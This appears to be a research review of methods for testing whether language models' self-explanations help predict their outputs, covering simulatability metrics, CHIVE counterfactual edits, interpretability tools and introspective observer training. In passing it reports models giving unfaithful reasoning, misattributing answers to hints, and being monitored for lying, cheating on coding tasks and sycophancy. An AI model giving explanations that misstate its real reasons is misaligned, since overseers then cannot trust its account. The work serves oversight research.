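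Researchers could also vary what they add to the patient's question. One version would keep the facts but use a more anxious tone, and another would add a relevant fact, such as the caffeine supplement. If the tone changed the advice more than rerunning the same question did, that would be a flaw in the model. If only the supplement changed the advice, the change would be reasonable, and the remaining question would be whether the model's explanation should have mentioned that possibility. A physician would need to confirm that each change was as relevant or irrelevant as intended.

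An abstract explanation of medical advice might still score well only because most advice names a cause and a next step, so the experiment would also need a baseline without explanations. Even then, it would separate the effect of the task only from the effect of the explanation's form. The two tasks also differ in subject, so testing the difference between skill and knowledge requires a medical task that relies on a given text and a news task that relies on stored facts. For example, a model could summarize a patient's medical notes and write the background to a news event from memory. If the difference between skill and knowledge explains the original result, explanations should predict the summaries of medical notes better than the news backgrounds.

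## How much does the explanation add to the prediction?

Suppose 75% of the units in a model's explanations appear in its summaries of new articles, but 70% would appear in any competent summary of those articles. The explanations then add only five percentage points to what a reader could have expected anyway. Limpijankit and colleagues report how often the expected units appeared, but not how often they would have appeared without the explanation's guidance, so their precision scores don't show that explanations improved anyone's predictions.

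### Units that any summary would contain

The average can also hide which units are informative. Here is the same example with four units and invented rates:

| Unit in the explanation | This model's summaries | Other competent summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Main event | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Date of the event | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Quote | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Related earlier events | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.70 |

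The reader learns something specific to this model only from the quote. Any writer would include the main event in the summary, and the model gives dates slightly less often than other writers do.

Accounting for base rates could reverse the ranking of the two tasks. In the human annotation experiment, precision averaged about 0.85 for summaries and 0.55 for medical advice. If other models' summaries contained 75% of the expected units and their medical advice contained 20%, the explanations would add 10 points for summaries and 35 for advice. These base rates are invented, but a gap in this direction is plausible because most news summaries include a main event and a date, while few pieces of medical advice recommend a bacterial culture.

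How much an explanation adds also depends on whether the reader has seen the model's original output. In the medical examples in the study's prompts, the original advice already contains every step in the explanation, so a reader could copy the steps from the advice and make the same prediction without the explanation. An explanation of a summary adds more for such a reader, because it gives a general pattern that the reader would otherwise have to guess from one example.

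### Vague explanations

The explanation "mention the main event" would have a precision close to 1. Its generality could also be high, because nearly every news article has a main event and the counterfactuals could cover anything from vaccines to rocket launches. But a reader would learn almost nothing from it. The yes/no test handles this case better, because the simulator would decline to predict.

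Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, noticed a similar loophole in another test. They asked models to black out the words that determine whether a text is positive or negative, and counted the redaction as faithful if the model could no longer classify the text. A model that blacked out everything would pass without revealing which words mattered. Madsen and colleagues did not see models do this, but in the study of summaries, the prompt pushed models toward vagueness by warning them not to be too specific.

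Limpijankit and colleagues' definition of a simulatable counterfactual does address vagueness, because it requires the expected outputs to be a small part of all possible outputs. Their formulas don't measure how small. One way to do so would be to collect reference summaries of each new article, written by other models or people under the same instructions, and count how many fit the explanation:

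narrowing = 1 − share of reference summaries that contain every expected unit

An explanation that narrows the possibilities is useful only if the model's own summaries fit it more often than the reference summaries do:

added value = share of the model's summaries that contain every expected unit − share of reference summaries that do

The table applies both formulas to invented rates:

| Explanation | Model's summaries that fit | Reference summaries that fit | Narrowing | Added value |
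|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention the main event | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Include a quote from a witness | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Include everyone's age | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

The explanation about ages narrows the possibilities most, but it is wrong about the model and adds nothing to the prediction. The explanation about quotes is the only useful one of the three, even though its precision is much lower than that of "mention the main event".

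The result depends on which models write the reference summaries. If the other models summarize almost the same way as the one being tested, even an accurate explanation will add little by this measure, although someone who has never read a model's summary might learn a lot from it. To find out what an explanation adds for a particular reader, researchers have to compare that reader's predictions with and without it.

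### Predicting yes/no answers

In a January 2026 comparison using StrategyQA questions, Hong and Roth had predictors answer each new question first without the explanation and then again with it.

The 28 students' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% after they read GPT-4's explanations. That is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. No comparison group answered twice without explanations, so some of this rise may come from seeing the same questions again. Even so, a large rise in confidence with almost no rise in accuracy is bad for anyone who relies on the explanations.

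The participants' notes show how an explanation can mislead. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that the model would call police officers' work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite the comparison as a persuasive detail that does not determine the model's next answer but can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

Language models acting as judges gained far more than people did. Explanations raised accuracy by an average of about 30 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 15 for GPT-4.1, a stronger judge that already predicted well without them. But unlike the students, the judges could decline to predict, and the researchers counted each refusal as a wrong answer. The figures below are for GPT-4's chain-of-thought explanations, tested on new questions that GPT-4 wrote:

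| Judge | Explanation | Questions answered | Accuracy when answering | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | No | 57% | 84% | 48% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Yes | 91% | 88% | 81% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 77% | 86% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 92% | 88% | 81% |

The explanations mainly made the judges answer more often. If GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on the questions it answered had stayed at 84%, its overall accuracy would still have risen to about 77%, so answering more questions accounts for around 29 points of its 33-point gain. If declined questions had been answered by coin flip, the gains would have been about 16 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 7 for GPT-4.1.

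The extra answers have some value, because knowing when an explanation supports a prediction is a useful skill. But the judges' gains are a poor guide to what people would gain. On the questions both answered, judges and people made the same prediction only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if both had flipped coins.

### Predicting short answers

The same two researchers studied a task closer to text generation in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, published in June 2026. They used 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0. Both questions in a pair are about the same Wikipedia passage, and some questions have no answer in the passage. Three small open models answered the questions with a phrase from the passage or "NA". GPT-5 mini used each model's answer to one question to predict that model's answer to the other, with and without an explanation.

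The gains, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Chain-of-thought, exact match | Chain-of-thought, F1 | Post-hoc, exact match | Post-hoc, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.0 | 26.7 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.4 | 22.4 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.3 | 24.0 | 4.5 | 3.2 |

For Llama, chain-of-thought explanations corrected 332 predictions and made 43 correct ones wrong. This is a large gain, but the prompts printed in the paper give GPT-5 mini the two questions and the first answer without the passage, so the explanations may have helped more by supplying information about the passage than about the model.

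In one of the paper's examples, the question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, GPT-5 mini predicted that the model would answer "1890". Given the model's reasoning, which included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, GPT-5 mini correctly predicted "NA". Anyone who could read the passage would have known that it gives no date for an Office of Eastern Medicine.

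A control experiment strengthens this concern. The researchers replaced Llama's explanation with a statement that the model had relied on a certain sentence, which they picked at random from the passage. This false explanation raised exact matches by 4.5 points, more than Llama's own post-hoc explanations did. When they used the sentence that had most influenced Llama's answer, the gain was 16.9 points, so the choice of sentence matters too. Chain-of-thought explanations could owe part of their advantage over post-hoc explanations to the prompt, which asked models to cite evidence from the passage step by step.

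The researchers also tested whether one model's reasoning helps predict another model's answers. These are the gains in exact matches:

| Model whose answers GPT-5 mini predicted | With its own reasoning | With the other two models' reasoning (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.0 | 20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.4 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.3 | 21.0 |

A model's own reasoning helped most in every case, but about nine-tenths of the gain remained when the reasoning came from a different model. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage or task that any of the three models could have supplied.

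Leaked passage content can't explain all of the benefit. In another experiment, the researchers trained a small student model to imitate each model's answers, then tested it on new questions with the passage but no explanation. Training the student on the model's reasoning as well raised exact matches by 15.3 points for Llama but only 3.3 for Mistral. Reasoning can evidently contain information that helps to imitate a model, though how much it helps varies greatly between models.

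### Normalized simulatability gain

A predictor that is right 60% of the time without explanations can gain up to 40 points, while one that is right 90% of the time can gain only 10. Mayne and colleagues correct for this by dividing the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For Claude Opus 4.5, explanations raised the predictors' average accuracy from 74.0% to 81.4%. The gain is 7.4 points out of a possible 26.0, or about 28%. A gain of 100% would mean the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative percentage would mean they made predictions worse.

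Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, the normalized gain ranged from 11% to 37%. The main results cover only questions with two possible answers. Most require a judgment based on a short profile, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon leave. Each counterfactual is another profile from the same dataset that differs in one or two features. This largely avoids leaked content, because the predictor sees the complete new profile whether or not it also sees the explanation.

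Some explanations made predictions worse, although the averages don't show this. On moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, Gemma 3 12B's explanations had a normalized gain of −30%.

Normalized gain also does not fully remove the effect of the predictor's ability. Explanations raised the accuracy of Qwen3-32B from 65.0% to 76.9% and that of Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger predictor, from 79.4% to 84.2%, which are normalized gains of about 34% and 23%. One reason for the difference is that weaker predictors too often predicted that a different profile would get a different answer. When the model's answer had stayed the same, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 39% of the time without explanations and 20% with them. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 17% and 12%. Part of the measured gain therefore comes from reducing this error, which a simple warning to the predictor might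 also have done.

Most of the benefit did not depend on which model wrote the explanation, as in the transfer test on SQuAD. When Mayne and colleagues substituted explanations from other model families, the normalized gain, originally between 30% and 36%, fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The two studies tested different models on different questions, and GPT-5 mini, the main predictor on SQuAD, was only one of five predictors here. Their agreement is therefore fairly good evidence that little of an explanation's predictive value is specific to the model that wrote it.

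### Simulators that solve the task themselves

Poché and colleagues reported in September 2026 that language models simulating a text classifier often need no explanation because they can do the task themselves. The models matched the classifier more than 70% of the time on several datasets when given only a task description and the class names. The researchers chose texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would have scored 50%. To reach 70%, a simulator had to share at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes.

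Adding explanations changed few of the predictions. For a classifier that sorted biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, an explanation that described the classifier's dentist class with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor" led to the same average score as one that used "Dentistry" and "teeth". Replacing the class names with neutral labels forced simulators to use the explanations, but it also rewarded explanations that only revealed what each label stood for. The simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger ones might use explanations better.

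A simulator can take the same shortcut with long texts. If a model has to predict another model's summary, it can write its own summary of the article and predict that the other will be similar. This is a sensible way to predict, but it doesn't use the explanation, and an evaluation without a baseline would attribute all of the resulting accuracy to the explanation.

### What carries over to long texts

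For summaries and medical advice, no published study appears to have compared predictions of the content made with an explanation to those made without one. Mayne and colleagues and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* both leave generated text as an open problem. CHIVE, which tests explanations in conversations, has a baseline in which the predictor sees only the transcript, but it does not cover summaries or medical advice.

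The causes of inflated gains in the short-answer studies should also apply to long texts. Explanations will help strong predictors less, models that write alike will be able to explain one another, and an explanation will seem more useful if the predictor can't see the source text. But the size of the gains may differ greatly. Some of a summary's content is predictable by anyone, and some would not be repeated even by the same model on another run, so an explanation can only help with the rest. Explanations may be able to help more with medical advice, because a model can choose among many reasonable suggestions.

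### A baseline for summaries and advice

A suitable experiment would have predictors estimate what the new output will contain before anyone scores it. For each new article or patient, researchers could collect outputs from several models, including the one under test, and split them into units. Each unit would become a question, such as "Will the advice recommend an antihistamine?" Some units will be absent from the tested model's output, so a predictor could not succeed by answering "yes" to every question.

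The questions should not come only from the explanation. Asking whether the advice will include a bacterial culture suggests the idea to a predictor who has not read the explanation. A list of questions drawn from several outputs also counts content that the explanation omits. The original scoring rule does not penalize such omissions.

Separate groups of predictors would then receive different information. All of them would see the full text of the new article or the patient's question:

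| Additional information | What it allows researchers to measure |
|---|---|
| None | What people expect from any competent output |
| Original input and output | What one example reveals about the model |
| Original input and output, with another model's explanation | What an outside explanation adds to the example |
| Original input and output, with the model's own explanation | What the model's own explanation adds |

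The group that sees only the original input and output is the no-explanation baseline. Another group could see an explanation of an unrelated output, to check whether extra text changes the predictions even when it is irrelevant, as the random sentences did on SQuAD.

Predictors should give probabilities instead of yes/no answers, since an explanation can make an outcome more likely without making it certain. A common way to score a probability is to subtract it from 1 if the event happens or from 0 if it does not, and square the result. Lower scores are better. The example below uses the congested patient from Limpijankit and colleagues' paper, whose new advice was to try an antihistamine and possibly a saline spray. The probabilities are invented:

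| Unit | Without explanation | With explanation | In the new advice? | Squared error without | Squared error with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saline rinse or spray | 0.8 | 0.9 | Yes | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Antihistamine | 0.4 | 0.2 | Yes | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Bacterial culture | 0.6 | 0.8 | No | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Endoscopy or imaging | 0.6 | 0.8 | No | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Average | | | | 0.28 | 0.48 |

In this example, the explanation of the earlier advice makes the predictions worse, because it leads the reader to expect the model to suspect chronic sinusitis again. The original scoring rule gives it a precision of 0.33. Precision can't be negative, so it can't show that a reader would have predicted better without the explanation.

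The gain should also take account of variation between runs. If a unit appears in half of the model's responses to the same question, the best possible prediction is 0.5, and its squared error is always 0.25. Running each new input several times would give an estimate of this unavoidable error, and the result could then be a version of normalized gain:

normalized gain = (error without explanation − error with explanation) ÷ (error without explanation − unavoidable error)

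Mayne and colleagues show why this adjustment matters even for yes/no answers. Qwen3-32B's explanations had a normalized gain of 35.6%, but its answers varied so much that no explanation could have achieved more than 77.8%. Its explanations therefore achieved a little under half of the possible improvement.

The predictors should include people as well as a strong language model, with a separate result for each. The experiment would also have to be larger than the original one. Suppose the gain varies from one explanation to another with a standard deviation of 0.3, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an average gain of 0.05 at the usual 5% significance level. They would need:

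(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.3² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 282 explanations for each task

In the original automatic experiment, one of the medical averages was based on only 24.

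## Can explanations predict how a model behaves in ordinary conversations?

An observer can predict one named property of a text, such as whether a story is a comedy, rather than what the text will contain. In one conversation, a model turned a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline. When the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted" in the prompt was changed to "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy. An observer who knew the effect of the word "hooked" could have predicted which kind of story the model would write.

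The example comes from *Would this change your answer?*, which Adam Karvonen and three colleagues at Anthropic and its fellows program published in August 2026. Their automated procedure, Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits (CHIVE), finds unexpected behaviors in a model's responses and edits the prompt to discover their causes. It scores a prediction against the behavior rate, which is how often the behavior appears across repeated responses. This works for any kind of text because someone only has to answer yes or no to whether each response shows the behavior.

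### How CHIVE works

For their evaluations, the researchers used 4,714 prompts, mostly from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model under test writes 30 responses to each prompt.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and rates how unexpected the model's behavior is on a scale of 1 to 5. If the rating is at least 3 and the behavior occurs in at least 30% of responses, Opus writes a yes/no question that defines it.
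3. Opus edits the prompt in 10 to 15 different ways to test possible causes. The model writes 30 new responses to each edited prompt, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers the yes/no question for every response. Opus then writes an explanation of the behavior.
4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the explanation, and the researchers keep investigations that score at least 8 out of 10.

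The yes/no question stays the same throughout an investigation, so Opus can't redefine the behavior to fit a favored explanation, and the rates for different edits are comparable.

One investigation began with a user asking for an explanation of an animation script. Its function randomNum(max, min) multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min. For randomNum(10, 2), multiplying and rounding down gives a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result is from 2 to 11. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, gave the range as 2 to 9.

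Gemma misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 responses. When Opus renamed the parameters to a and b and changed nothing else, only 1 of 30 responses contained the error. Opus concluded that the names max and min had caused the error, because they suggest the limits of a range even though the function doesn't use them that way.

### Turning experiments into claims

The researchers use the measured results of the edits as the correct answers, rather than Opus's explanations, because many of the explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. From each investigation they take up to four claims that a particular edit would change the behavior rate by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if it changed the rate by at most 15. They leave out edits with effects in between.

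The table applies these thresholds to some of the randomNum experiments:

| Edit | Responses with the error | Change in rate | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename max and min as a and b | 1 of 30 | −83 points | True |
| Rename only min, as offset | 2 of 30 | −80 points | True |
| Rename only max, as a | 5 of 30 | −70 points | True |
| Ask Gemma to find bugs | 13 of 30 | −43 points | Left out |
| Rename max and min as upper and lower | 17 of 30 | −30 points | Left out |
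| Add a comment explaining what max and min do | 22 of 30 | −13 points | False |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 28 of 30 | +7 points | False |

The wide gap between the thresholds protects against chance. If the true rate is 50% both before and after an edit, the difference between two sets of 30 responses has a 95% margin of about:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 30) ≈ 0.25

A change of 50 points is far outside this margin, while a change of 20 could easily be due to chance. But the test misses real effects of moderate size. Asking Gemma to find bugs halved the number of errors, yet Opus's explanation mentions this result only as evidence against another possible cause, that Gemma had noticed the bug and was avoiding mentioning it.

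The researchers then remove claims whose cause is vague, claims whose result doesn't recur when another agent makes the same edit in its own words, and claims whose edit changed more than one thing. They want to exclude unstable details, such as the name of a story's main character changing from "Sarah" to "Anna" after minor rewording. They doubt that a reader could currently describe any property of the model that would predict such a change.

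For Gemma, 1,294 of 4,433 claims remained, or about 29%. The researchers dropped some of the others to balance the numbers of true and false claims. The false claims are not easy to dismiss, since each tests a cause that Opus had considered plausible.

### Do explanations help predict the effect of an edit?

The researchers asked Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B why they had behaved as they did. Five simulators, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, then judged claims using the transcript (the conversation including the model's response), with and without those explanations. The simulators did no better with the explanations than with the transcript alone.

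By contrast, Mayne and colleagues found gains for all 18 models they studied. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tasks may explain the difference, because those models explained classifications of structured profiles, whereas CHIVE covers mistakes and odd choices in open-ended conversations. The selection of cases probably matters too. A model that doesn't notice its own mistake is unlikely to explain it well, and the screening step removes unsurprising responses, which might be easier to explain.

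Reasoning that a model writes before its response can also mislead a reader. In one case, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When Opus moved the show from first on the list to last, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. A reader who trusted the reasoning would have expected the move to make no difference.

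The researchers also tested three interpretability tools that extract information from a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. An *activation oracle* is a model trained to answer questions about activations. A *natural-language autoencoder* describes activations in words, and a *sparse autoencoder* breaks them down into features with short labels. Each predictor could consult one tool up to five times before estimating the probability that a claim was true.

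The scores below are AUROCs for claims about Gemma. AUROC is the chance that a predictor assigns a higher probability to a randomly chosen true claim than to a randomly chosen false one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
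| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two of them made Gemini's predictions much worse. The tools didn't help with claims about Qwen3-8B either.

The predictors did use the tools' output. In one case, Gemma had to look up the goals of a channel on the streaming site Twitch, but the user hadn't named a channel. Gemma entered "xqc", the default value in the description of an unrelated tool. The natural-language autoencoder produced phrases about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor concluded that changing the default would make little difference. In fact, Gemma stopped entering "xqc" when the default was changed. The predictor had answered correctly when it had only the transcript.

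The autoencoder's descriptions usually covered both the edited feature and the behavior, but they explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. Predictors using this tool became more likely to expect no effect. Opus 4.8's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

The tools may still be useful despite these results. In Anthropic's post about *Would this change your answer?*, the researchers call the test a proxy, because anyone who can run the model can make the edit and see what happens. Interpretability tools are more valuable when that is impossible, for example when investigators want to know whether a model suspected that it was being tested. In a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum copy of the post, a co-author adds that the test favors methods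 based on inputs and outputs, since every behavior depends on something in the prompt that an investigator can edit. But the tools could still have helped, because the decisive feature was often hard to spot, as with the position of *Phineas and Ferb*.

### Training models on the results

The researchers next trained each model on the results of edits to its own prompts. Each training example showed the model one of its transcripts and a claim, and the correct answer was "yes" or "no". Qwen3-8B received 36,824 examples and Qwen3.5-397B received 40,368.

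Both models improved substantially on investigations they had not seen in training. Their AUROC came within 0.03 of the score Opus 4.8 achieved by reading the same transcripts. This was also true for transcripts from PETRI, an automated tool that puts models in difficult situations to look for misconduct.

The training also helped on a different task. The researchers added hints to prompts, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer, and asked the model whether its answer would change without the hint. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered "yes" almost every time. Some prompts were posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly, with the user's opinion added as the hint. On these posts, the trained Qwen3-8B answered "yes" in 82% of cases where the opinion had changed its answer and 9% of cases where it had not. Qwen3.5-397B improved less on these posts, going from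 never answering "yes" to doing so in 11% of cases where the opinion had changed its answer.

A yes/no answer about one edit isn't very useful by itself, because the person asking must already suspect the cause and could run the edit instead. An explanation could reveal a cause that nobody thought to test. The researchers therefore also trained models to write explanations like those Opus produced, with lists of causes, experiments and rejected alternatives.

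Here the results were mixed. The researchers asked the models why they had given their answers, and a judge checked whether the explanations blamed the hint. The table gives the share that did, with 150 cases for each percentage:

| Model | Opinion mattered | Opinion did not matter | Exam hint mattered | Exam hint did not matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 1% | 1% | 9% | 1% |
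| Qwen3-8B after training | 84% | 82% | 59% | 58% |
| Qwen3.5-397B before training | 0% | 0% | 38% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B after training | 61% | 31% | 70% | 29% |

Training made Qwen3-8B attribute its answers to hints much more often, but it did so about as often when the hints hadn't mattered as when they had. Its overall accuracy therefore stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. Someone who looked only at the cases where the hint mattered would have wrongly concluded that the model had become much more honest.

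Qwen3.5-397B did learn to distinguish the cases somewhat, and its accuracy rose from 59% to 68%. Opus 4.8 scored 64% when it explained the same answers from the transcript. Opus did better than the trained model on the exam questions, but it scored only 50% on the cases involving a user's opinion because it attributed the answer to that opinion every time.

The trained models' explanations of behaviors found by CHIVE helped weak simulators, such as Gemma 3 12B and 27B, but made strong ones, such as Opus 4.8, less accurate. The explanations confidently described the effects of specific edits but were often wrong. Weak simulators could still benefit from them because they predicted poorly from the transcript alone. Strong simulators already made more correct predictions, so there were more that a wrong explanation could change.

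The researchers think these tests may understate what the models learned, because an explanation can correctly identify one cause without covering the edit in a particular claim. When they selected behaviors with a single clear trigger, the trained models' explanations mentioned the trigger more often than before training. They consider this evidence preliminary because the same automated procedure produced both the training data and the correct answers.

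### Predicting the rate after an edit

A yes/no claim doesn't distinguish a 50-point change from a 95-point change. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) instead uses CHIVE to ask for the behavior rate after the edit. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to take a separate role, the *observer*, in which it answers questions about its own behavior. The observer sees the conversation, one of the model's responses, the current behavior rate and a description of the edit. It then reasons in writing and predicts the new rate as a percentage.

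In one example, a message contains a Spanish phrase that means roughly "do whatever you want". In 3 of 10 responses, the model replied as if the phrase were a greeting, without addressing its meaning. The edit removes a paragraph telling the model that it has access to a search engine. After the edit, 2 of 10 responses showed the same behavior.

Ten responses give only a rough estimate of the true rate, and finding no cases among ten doesn't prove that the behavior never happens. The researchers therefore move each target slightly toward 50%. If k of 10 responses show the behavior, the target y and the reward for predicting a rate p are:

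y = (k + 0.5) ÷ 11

reward = 1 − (p − y)²

In the example, y is 2.5 ÷ 11, or about 0.23. A prediction of 20% earns a reward of 0.999 and a prediction of 80% earns 0.67. Predicting that the rate will stay at 30% earns 0.995, so a high reward doesn't show that the observer understood the edit. The training data contained 4,520 such questions, and in 1,608 of them the behavior never occurred after the edit. Interpreting the observer's predictions would require comparing them with simple rules such as "the rate won't change". The researchers set aside 200 rate questions for testing but report no score for them.

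They instead report how well the observer detects problems such as lying, cheating on coding tasks and changing an answer to please the user. Training the observer on both the rate questions and multiple-choice questions about future responses raised its average AUROC on five tests from 0.719 to 0.823 when it reasoned before answering. GLM-5.3, a much larger model that only read the transcripts, scored 0.822.

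The observer did best without reasoning, scoring 0.907 compared with 0.828 for GLM-5.3. But it had already reached about 0.90 after an earlier stage of training that contained no rate questions, so there is little evidence that learning to predict rates produced the best result.

The two studies' results also differ on whether a model has an advantage in predicting itself. In the CHIVE study, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B learned to predict each other as well as themselves. In the observer study, two other models trained on the same data about Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.684 and 0.647, compared with the observer's 0.907. The researchers take this as evidence that access to the model's own internal processing helps. However, GLM-5.3 scored well above those two models without this training, so the training may have worked badly for them.

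Activations were more useful in one of the observer study's additional tests. Predictors saw only a user's prompt and answered multiple-choice questions about the model's upcoming response, such as how it would begin or which example it would name. An activation oracle answered 71% correctly, the observer 63% and GLM-5.3 48%. This is consistent with the CHIVE result, because the questions concern the prompt the model is already processing. Activations may contain information about the model's response to that prompt but not about how it would respond to an edited one.

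### Strengths and limits of behavior rates

Measuring a behavior rate is like checking a single atomic unit across many responses. Repeating the original prompt shows how often the behavior occurs without the edit, so random variation between responses is less likely to be mistaken for an effect of the edit. The measure can also distinguish opposite advice if the question is precise. For the patient with chest pain, the answer to "Does the response tell the patient to stop taking the supplement?" is "no" if the advice is to continue.

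The same answer applies if the advice never mentions the supplement, so the rate combines two different outcomes. The randomNum question has the same problem, because it counts a response as free of the error if the response gives the correct range or doesn't state one. An edit that made Gemma stop discussing the range would appear to have fixed the mistake. Separate questions for each outcome would solve this, as the three radiology criteria do for atomic units.

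Testing one property also leaves most of a response unexamined. An explanation could let someone predict perfectly whether a story is a comedy but reveal nothing about its plot, length or characters. In CHIVE, Opus chooses the property after reading the responses, so the questions concern whatever Opus flagged as odd, which may not be what a patient or a newspaper reader wants to predict.

CHIVE also favors behaviors with clear causes. *Why Did My Model Do That?*, a set of investigations of open models, reports that investigators can sometimes find a simple decisive factor, but that this is much harder in more complex settings. Removing CHIVE's filters did not change the main results, and the interpretability tools still gave no improvement across the full set of 4,433 claims about Gemma. But even the unfiltered claims come from investigations in which the judge found good evidence for a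 cause.

Some of the behaviors that the filters exclude are more predictable than the researchers expected. On claims with vague causes, the trained Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.848 and the trained Qwen3.5-397B had 0.852, compared with 0.822 and 0.811 for Opus 4.8 on the same claims. The trained models had evidently learned patterns in their behavior that are hard to state as a cause. An explanation written for people might not convey such patterns, even if they are predictable.

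Behavior rates would also suit the baseline experiment outlined earlier, which covers summaries and medical advice and isn't restricted to surprising responses. Predictors would estimate how often each suggestion appears in 30 responses to a patient's message, instead of whether it appears in one.
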